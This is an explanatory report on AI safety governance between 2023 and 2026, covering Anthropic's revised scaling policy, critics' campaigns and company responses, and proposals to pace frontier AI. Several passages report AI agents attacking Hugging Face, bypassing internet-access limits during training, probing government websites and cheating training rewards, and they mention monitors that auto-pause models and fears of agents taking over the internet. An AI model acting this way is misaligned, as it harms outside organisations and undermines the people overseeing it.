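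Anthropic added some new checks on itself. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already impose. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review. The company has reported some progress on its roadmap, but the first two goals it met were launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

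### What supporters and critics said

The two GovAI analysts who reviewed the new policy disliked it at first but became more positive about it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they expected a real pause to attract attention in a way a risk report would not. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it now says that competition prevents it from doing what safety requires.

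Karnofsky was much more enthusiastic. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of scaling policies, and that he always saw the original policy as a first draft. He regrets that people treated it as a "sacred cow". He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

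One critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had complained to Anthropic employees that the company had broken its promise not to advance the state of the art. The critic reported being told more than a dozen times that this promise was vaguer than the scaling policy, which was an explicit commitment to which people should hold the company. Another commenter wrote that dropping the commitment broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

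The first critic did not object to Karnofsky's own writing, in which he had suggested since 2023 that companies keep an escape clause in case of dangerous rivals. The critic argued that if Anthropic had clearly said the same thing at the start, it would have been making a very different commitment.

Anthropic changed the policy through the procedure it had published, so it did not violate the policy. But it had told the British government that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part, and according to the first critic, its employees had called the policy an explicit commitment. Anyone who relied on those statements has a fair complaint.

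### From company frameworks to law

The policy did have lasting effects outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own informed both laws and the EU's code of practice.

These laws mostly let companies decide what goes into their frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. This law would therefore probably have allowed Anthropic to drop its pause promise, since it explained why. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for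 its legal duties, so California may not enforce the policy that Anthropic's critics care about.

Reformers had sought more in an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies much more on disclosure. Voluntary policies may have made weak regulation easier to pass and strong regulation harder, because lawmakers could satisfy the demand for action by writing existing practice into law. But SB 1047's opponents defeated it before the governor had such a bill to sign instead.

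### Did cooperation speed up the race?

Abolitionists argue that people who feared AI brought superintelligence closer by giving these companies researchers, ideas and a good reputation. They consider this much more serious than a lapsed promise.

Much of their evidence comes from the years before Anthropic existed. Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI and co-led the teams that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, while many colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He planned for OpenAI to get ahead and then spend time on safety before releasing anything. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta used it to argue for larger models of their own.

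Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic also published the "scaling laws" that year. These showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, which gave other companies a reason to buy chips. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano, Amodei and others had developed as an alignment technique, made the models follow instructions well enough to sell. After the group left to found Anthropic, prominent members of the safety community encouraged engineers to apply there.

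Reformists reply that others would have built the same systems with less care. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network these models rely on, and some of its researchers wanted to train much larger ones. At OpenAI, people worried about AI's dangers weren't the only ones interested in scale. Alec Radford, who built the first GPT, and Sutskever would probably have pursued it anyway.

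Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, disputes that the race was inevitable. She argues that before ChatGPT no other company or investor, in China or Silicon Valley, was willing to spend as much as OpenAI on scaling language models. This is good evidence that OpenAI made the race start earlier, perhaps by a few years, but weaker evidence that nobody else would have started it, since chips were becoming cheaper and the method was already public.

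The strength of the reformist reply depends heavily on the year. In 2019, when hardly anyone else was training models on this scale, a worried researcher who pushed for a bigger one probably brought the danger closer. By 2024 several rich companies were competing, and one more safety researcher at Anthropic would have changed the pace very little.

The harm also depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Christiano, who helped invent one of the techniques in question, has argued that slower progress would have let cheap computing power build up, so that companies could later have scaled up very quickly. He guessed that avoiding this did more good than all the safety work the community would have done in the time gained. His critics answer that when companies buy more chips, manufacturers make more, so racing early adds to the supply instead of using it up. Nobody has measured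 either effect.

Abolitionists can't blame this entirely on people who cooperated. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first major investors. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust DeepMind. Some opponents of the AI safety movement think its warnings caused the damage, because telling ambitious people that a technology will be supremely powerful makes them want to build it. If they are right, a campaign for a ban could make generals want to build it too.

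Cooperation also occupied people who could have worked on something else. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic who had spoken to Anthropic's staff guessed that around 60% of the field's talent and funding had shifted to plans built on testing models and making conditional commitments. Another participant thought this estimate was too high, because many people had worked on techniques for reducing misalignment. When someone from METR said it had hired only two or three people from full-time technical safety jobs, a reader named fourteen employees who had been part of the community for years. METR would have employed some of these people anyway, since its measurements are useful to critics of every kind.

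### Why the record is hard to read

A company may grant a request for reasons of its own. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's scaling policy for the company's filters against requests for help with biological weapons, but some other companies now run similar filters. They may be following Anthropic's example, or they may want to avoid lawsuits and bad headlines. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic would probably have built similar filters without the policy, though perhaps later and less thoroughly.

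Incidents can also change companies' behavior more than years of criticism. Campaigners had been asking for pauses since 2023, and OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after it found that its newest model was extremely good at hacking and that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Critics may still deserve some credit, because they had spent three years describing a pause as the responsible response to such a case, and OpenAI had written a framework that called for stricter controls on models with dangerous hacking ability.

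A promise may also have lasting effects after it lapses. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years, but the laws that require safety frameworks are still in force, and critics can quote the 2023 footnote against the company.

The opposite effect is just as plausible, because a company that withdraws a famous promise and loses few customers shows its rivals that they can do the same. GovAI's analysts feared this. But OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause, so Anthropic can't have started the retreat.

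### What each side should have predicted

In 2023 the reformists expected frameworks to spread from company to company and then into law. They also hoped that tests would reveal danger clearly enough to create agreement, and that companies would pause if their safeguards fell behind. The frameworks spread and governments began to require them, but the thresholds produced little agreement, and federal action on safety has been slow. Anthropic judges its own record in much the same way. Reformists who relied on companies to pause were wrong on the most important point.

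Abolitionists should have predicted that a company would keep its promises until they threatened its position and then rewrite them, which is roughly what happened. Some of them now claim to have known all along. In an exchange about *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Yudkowsky writes that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. A reader wanted better evidence than people's memories of what Yudkowsky used to say, which is fair because anyone can claim foresight after the event.

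Campos has a better claim to foresight. In October 2023 he wrote about his doubts over the "white knight clause", the exception for companies with dangerous rivals. Anthropic widened its own exception a year later, and in 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause, arguing that responsible developers must not fall behind. Campos also expected lawmakers to accept a weak version of the policies, which describes SB 53 fairly well.

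But Anthropic activated burdensome protections in 2025, when it was still unsure whether its model was dangerous, and kept them after the rewrite. Someone who thought the frameworks were worthless should not have expected either. The abolitionists' alternative has not done well either. No government has set the limits on the size of training runs that many of them asked for in 2023, and Karnofsky says in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he has seen roughly no appetite for such limits. Another participant there nonetheless conceded that a critic's view of scaling policies had held up better than their own, without accepting all of its implications.

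Abolitionists better predicted what companies would do under competition, while reformists better predicted what governments would pass. Neither result shows how a company would behave under a law requiring it to stop, because no government has passed one.

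## How companies answer reformers and advocates of a halt

Between 2024 and 2026, the frontier companies variously ignored their critics, replied in public, arranged meetings, changed their own practices, took legal action and tightened security. Reformists won most of the concessions but also received most of the subpoenas. Advocates of a halt had the most success when they made requests that reformists might also have made.

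### Two quick corrections

In May 2024 OpenAI took only days to start dropping the terms that kept former employees from criticising it. That summer Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked some departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and had forbidden them to mention the promise. One of Anthropic's co-founders soon replied in the same discussion. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

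Neither correction delayed a model. The companies' staff also knew these critics well. OpenAI's critics had worked there, and Habryka ran the forum where many safety researchers argued about their field.

### Open letters and subpoenas

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board still controlled the business it had set up to raise money. The company planned to end that control. In April 2025 a group that included former employees published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Less than two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Its chairman said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general.

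That was a large concession, but OpenAI probably made it because of the officials the signatories had written to, not because the letter persuaded the company. Those officials could challenge the restructuring in court, so OpenAI had to satisfy them.

Critics still had questions about the revised plan. That August the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, organised an open letter putting them to OpenAI. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a man knocked on Johnston's door with legal papers on 19 August.

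When Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission, OpenAI used the case to send its critics subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven non-profits that had received them. According to Particle.news, six had no part in the lawsuit and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. OpenAI wanted information about their donors and every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

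Johnston wrote that OpenAI had in practice asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported in October that, had the company asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Nathan Calvin as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. Calvin's organisation, Encode, had criticised the restructuring and worked on California's SB 53. In an account quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill.

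Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and using a sheriff was standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

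Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask about Musk's money, but it is less clear why the company needed Calvin's private messages about a bill that would also bind Musk's AI company. Some OpenAI employees publicly doubted the tactic. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that it didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which the governor signed that September, but they hurt the critics. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage. After OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the subpoenas still worried leaders of other non-profits. The lawsuit failed in May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

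Asking for reform therefore did not protect groups from subpoenas. Encode and the Midas Project wanted stricter rules and more openness, and neither had asked OpenAI to stop building AI. FLI, which published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence that October, said it had also received a subpoena. OpenAI had a better reason to ask FLI about Musk, because he had given FLI money in its early years.

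### PauseAI and the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI wants an indefinite international pause, but its main campaign against Google in 2025 asked for much less. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without publishing anything about the model's safety tests. Google had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models. In Seoul in 2024, it had promised to assess models before deploying them and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in the assessment.

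Google first answered that the promise did not apply yet. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card, the document that usually reports a model's tests, would come with the full launch. TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. OpenAI gave a similar defence that spring when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

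On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported the missing document as an apparent breach of Google's commitments. Google told the magazine it had tested the model internally but did not answer when asked directly whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been involved. A week later Google published a short model card with a "preview" version of essentially the same model. On 28 April it added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming any, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

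The criticism may well have hurried Google, because the company published the card before the full launch, and Doshi had tied its release to that launch. But Google already had test results and intended to publish some of them, so a journalist's questions may have brought the release forward by a few weeks and changed little else.

PauseAI pressed Google on what was still missing. On 30 June it held what was then its biggest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. The group wrote in *The Google DeepMind Protest* that its "ultimate goal" was a moratorium but that it needed "basic accountability" now. It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that tested each model, with the dates of their tests. Any reformist could have made these requests, and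 Google could have granted them all without training fewer models.

PauseAI's UK branch then asked lawmakers to sign an open letter, and its members emailed their own MPs about it. Sixty parliamentarians signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. Croft compared Google to a car maker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

The letter came out on 29 August, and Google answered the same day. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked the model. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and admitted that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the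 release.

Google answered a question it had avoided since April, but it did not accept that it had broken a promise, and its statements to the two magazines did not include the timetable that PauseAI wanted. Google has a reasonable defence on testing, because the Seoul commitments require companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Its defence on openness is much weaker, because it had promised to explain how governments were involved and did so only after five months and a letter from sixty lawmakers.

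Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby. He also said that voluntary commitments were not working and that the UK needed "real regulation". A modest request like this one can help a group that wants a halt whatever the company does. If Google complies, the public learns more about the tests, and if it refuses, the group has better evidence that laws are needed.

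### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Three days after the letter came out, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Dario Amodei explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Almost two weeks later the company had not responded publicly.

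The first two demands would have ended or transformed Anthropic's business, but a meeting would have taken an hour, and Amodei often explains in public why he builds AI. Anthropic never said why it didn't agree to a meeting, but it may have worried that doing so would encourage more hunger strikes outside its office.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, joined the hunger strike several days later outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked for less than Reichstadter did: that DeepMind halt development if other companies did the same. He stopped on 11 September on the advice of two doctors, after fainting, while another protester, Denys Sheremet, continued. DeepMind told The Verge that safety had always been a priority but did not address the request.

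The strikers had some hope of reaching the staff. Reichstadter told Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI's founders left PauseAI over tactics. In Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Holly Elmore says she kicked them out because they wanted to break the law. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chains.

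A judge then ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises, and police jailed him that December for allegedly violating the order. In 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, of trespassing and interfering with a business, among other offences. The district attorney brought that case, so OpenAI's role was mainly to call the police.

Stop AI wanted a trial for the publicity. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes Kaufmyn as prepared to serve time if it would help spread the group's warnings. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The subpoena could have forced him to answer the blockaders' questions under oath, and a judge left it to the trial judge to decide whether he had to.

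OpenAI took its strongest security measure in response to a reported threat, not a request. On 21 November 2025, it told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Stop AI's other founder, Sam Kirchner, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says that it removed him and remains committed to nonviolence. But OpenAI had to protect its staff, and after such a threat employees may be much less willing to go outside and talk to protesters.

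### "I would stop if the others did"

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked about a universal pause. No other chief executive of a frontier AI company has come closer to agreeing with the hunger strikers. Stop The AI Race (2026), the group Trazzi organises, counted his answer as a success because it was its members' main request at DeepMind the previous September.

But Hassabis may not have changed his mind. He has said he refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because a pause by its signatories alone would be useless. He said the whole world would have to stop, including China, and asked who would monitor it. He also shared Belrose's worry that chips would keep improving during a pause. His answer at Davos was warmer, but he was supposing that everyone would join, which removes his main objection. The strikers may have made the interviewer's question more likely,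 but nobody has shown that they did.

Amodei said at Davos that he too would prefer a slower pace. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, his reason for not slowing is that an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce. Stop The AI Race also cites his remark that he would "figure something out" if the race were only between him and Hassabis. These answers shift the question from whether a company should stop to whether everyone could be made to, which no single protest can settle.

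The group also counted OpenAI's charter as a similar promise. That is too generous, because the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project finish.

Protesters then tried to get firm commitments. More than 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026 to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). On 21 March, protesters marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco to ask each chief executive to promise to pause if every other major lab credibly did the same. Trazzi told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that he thought a conditional pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it.

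A company that promises to pause if its rivals do gives up little if they never stop, and by July the marchers had reduced the commitment further by making it depend on China stopping too. Yet they were still asking for the promise. Trazzi (2026) argues in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to it. The companies' reluctance suggests that they saw some risk in making the promise, perhaps that critics would later quote it against them, as they had done with Anthropic's promise to pause.

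That month Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that no lab could risk slowing down alone. By September both Altman and Amodei wanted governments to intervene. Stop The AI Race then appealed to government too, marching to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. A city government has much less power over the companies than the federal government does, and any rule it made would not apply to DeepMind's London offices.

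### The responses compared

The table lists reformist demands first, whoever made them, followed by demands for a halt.

| When | Who asked, and for what | What the company did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Former OpenAI staff, for freedom to criticise it | Apologised and began dropping the terms within days | Public reply, change of practice |
| Summer 2024 | Habryka, for the same at Anthropic | Co-founder soon promised not to enforce the terms against safety concerns | Public reply, change of practice |
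| April 2025 | Journalists and outside experts, for Google's safety report | Published a short one a week after Fortune's story | Change of practice |
| April 2025 | Former OpenAI staff and others, for continued non-profit control | Talked to officials and kept that control, in under two weeks | Meeting, change of practice |
| August 2025 | The Midas Project, for answers on OpenAI's restructuring | Served a subpoena later that month | Legal step |
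| August 2025 | PauseAI and 60 lawmakers, for Google to keep its promises | Denied any breach but named some testers the same day | Public reply |
| February 2025 | Stop AI, for an end to OpenAI's work | Called the police at once | Security measure |
| September 2025 | Reichstadter, for Anthropic to stop and for a meeting | Nothing public in almost two weeks | Silence |
| September 2025 | Trazzi and Sheremet, for DeepMind to halt if others did | Issued a general statement, and Hassabis made his remark four months later | Public reply |
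| March 2026 | Stop The AI Race, for promises to pause if others did | Made no promise by July that Trazzi accepted | Public remarks, no commitment |

### Why the responses differ

PauseAI's experience is the best evidence that a critic's overall stance affects a company's response less than the particular demand does. Google knew that the group wanted a moratorium, because PauseAI had said so on the page advertising its protest, but it still answered the lawmakers' letter within a day and disclosed new information. When PauseAI's supporters and their allies marched for a pause, they used the same lawful tactics but got no commitment. However, sixty parliamentarians backed PauseAI in August 2025, and Google might have treated a letter signed only by activists quite differently.

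The size of the request explains more, since most of the concessions in the table required little of the companies. The exception is OpenAI's retreat over non-profit control, where officials had the power to impose serious consequences if it refused. A halt is about the largest demand anyone could make of these companies, and so far no official with that kind of power has supported one.

A reformist who quotes a company's own promise gives the company a specific claim to answer. The company can comply, as Google partly did, or argue that the promise doesn't cover the case, as Google did by calling a release "experimental". A company that has never promised to stop can ignore a demand to stop without seeming evasive.

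The protesters' tactics explain why police came to OpenAI's door. A company would probably call the police on people blocking its entrance whatever they wanted, and the officers offered to let the protest continue a few feet away. Tactics don't explain every response, because Anthropic ignored hunger strikers who obstructed nobody. Tactics are also hard to compare between the two kinds of critics. People chain doors or go without food when they think the danger is extreme, and those people usually want a halt, so the table includes no one who used such methods to ask for a model card.

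Former employees and Habryka, the critics with the best standing among staff, got the fastest corrections, but they also made some of the smallest requests. Sympathy among staff had clear limits. Achiam publicly doubted the subpoenas, but OpenAI did not apologise for them, and Trazzi's background in AI research won him no concessions from DeepMind.

The evidence here comes only from responses that somebody chose to make public. A researcher who points out a mistake to a friend at a company may see it fixed within a week, and neither of them will mention it publicly. A company might also invite an activist to a private meeting on condition that nobody talks about it. A reformist's careful memo that gets no reply rarely makes the news, while a hunger strike outside an office does. The table therefore misses successes and failures that stayed private, and it probably misses more of the reformists'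 because they do more of their work in private.

FLI's survey of companies for its safety index avoids part of this problem, because FLI also names the companies that do not answer. Other critics could do the same by publishing a dated list of all their requests, including the ones companies ignored.

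## The companies' own calls for a slower pace, and how critics read them

Marchers in San Francisco asked three chief executives to promise a conditional pause, and less than three months later, in June 2026, Anthropic came close to making that promise. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the company's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

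Company leaders made several more statements like this over the next six months, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. Some critics think this happened because worried insiders finally spoke up, while others credit outside pressure or suspect a sales pitch.

### What company leaders asked for

Favaro and Clark offered to help build ways for companies to check on one another, but did not ask anyone to stop. In their view, a pause would be credible only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, and each could confirm that the others had. The labs would also have to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge. Favaro and Clark thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

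Some reporters missed the difference between calling for a pause and calling for the option to pause. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Campaigners corrected this in ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments test frontier models, as they do aircraft, and block the release of any that failed.

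On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day total, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, against 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was conspicuously missing.

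The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, so people with very different aims could sign it. One OpenAI researcher wanted the world to be able to enact a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban". Another OpenAI employee signed but promised to fight any permanent pause.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

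Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose made a similar argument in 2023. But Amodei thinks researchers now have the models they need, and that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

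His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need an exemption from competition law. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China in four stages, which The New Indian Express describes as running from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The newspaper's columnist saw a serious gap in the plan, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

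Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support within two days. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither statement fully endorsed the plan. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed and told the companies to police themselves without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals. Governments were not receptive either. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

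On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and some way of pacing the frontier as a whole. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and that the benefits of AI were great, and he thought it possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

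### Why training stopped, and who decided to restart it

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. The company stopped the final stages of training for its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

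These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model can also learn to earn the reward by cheating, and both companies partly blamed this for the incidents, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pause the model if the staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built something similar. These tools apply a conditional pause on a very small scale, with the advantage that no executive has to choose safety over a deadline.

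OpenAI paused again in late September. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had presumably resumed.

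Favaro and Clark had written that a credible pause needs a trigger, an end and a judge. An incident triggered each of these pauses, but the company itself judged when to end it. The warning also came too late by the standard of the 2023 scaling policies, under which tests were supposed to reveal a danger before it harmed anyone outside the company.

Anthropic next postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike the earlier delay, this one wasn't caused by an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

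Some critics accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. But Freedom Bunker itself notes that the company had disclosed the postponement in its listing documents in late October and explained it as protection against theft of the model. A company that misleads investors in such documents can face lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did not invent this reason a month later. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. The six-week delay is also only about a ninth of one year, the shorter of the delays that Amodei had said could make a large difference.

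Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build later ones, with an exception for safety research. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Less than two weeks earlier, Ban RSI had demanded outside the company's offices that the next generation of models never do this work.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and Claude Fable 5.2 about seven weeks later. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep a new model out of research for less than a third of the time before the next release, while a 60-day wait would keep it out for the whole period. The comparison is rough because companies finish training models well before they release them.

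The releases annoyed people who had read the September essay as a promise to stop. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay. "We called for pacing, not pausing," an Anthropic product manager told CNBC. By the end of November, the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

### What the outside evaluators could see

Amodei modelled embedded evaluators on the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would verify a company's safety practices, report incidents and check the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR do this.

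The Future of Life Institute cited a near doubling in Anthropic's speed of development against the company, a figure that came from METR's November report. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Zvi writes that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

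The arrangement still gave critics a figure they could use. But METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers and sees only what Anthropic allows it to see. If METR can't publish its best evidence, readers have to trust it as they previously had to trust the company.

### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

In the summer, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which, like their draft Great American AI Act, would turn state rules into federal law. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* says it would also give the government an emergency power to shut systems down, and require companies with very large revenues and AI budgets to get licences. It would permanently stop states from making their own rules on frontier AI. A Commerce Department official would enforce the law, and Zvi worried that if this official did nothing, nobody else could act. He also noted that the bill did not require companies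 to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level.

Anthropic had meanwhile been offering members of Congress its own draft, which leaked in the autumn. In *AI #191*, Zvi describes it as "similar to but weaker than" the FRONTIER Act. He thought the company's first attempts to explain itself made things worse, because its staff did not seem to understand the objection. He considered Amodei's later response better but still found the situation troubling.

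The objection is understandable, because Amodei was warning the public that AI might soon be beyond human control while his company was asking for weaker rules than two lawmakers had already proposed. His November essay is much tougher. He wants Congress to require the 60-to-90-day wait, let outside testers block releases, leave states free to go further and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. Criticism of the leaked draft may have pushed him towards this position, or he may have held it all along. Anthropic could show which by lobbying for a bill with these provisions.

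### Marketing, capture and sincerity

Sceptics suggested that the June essay might be marketing as soon as it came out. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic was preparing for its share listing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes him as saying that the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, summed up Anthropic's position as asking the government to "save us from... you". Critics who doubt the danger itself saw the essay as a repeat of the failed alarm of 2023, as in Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

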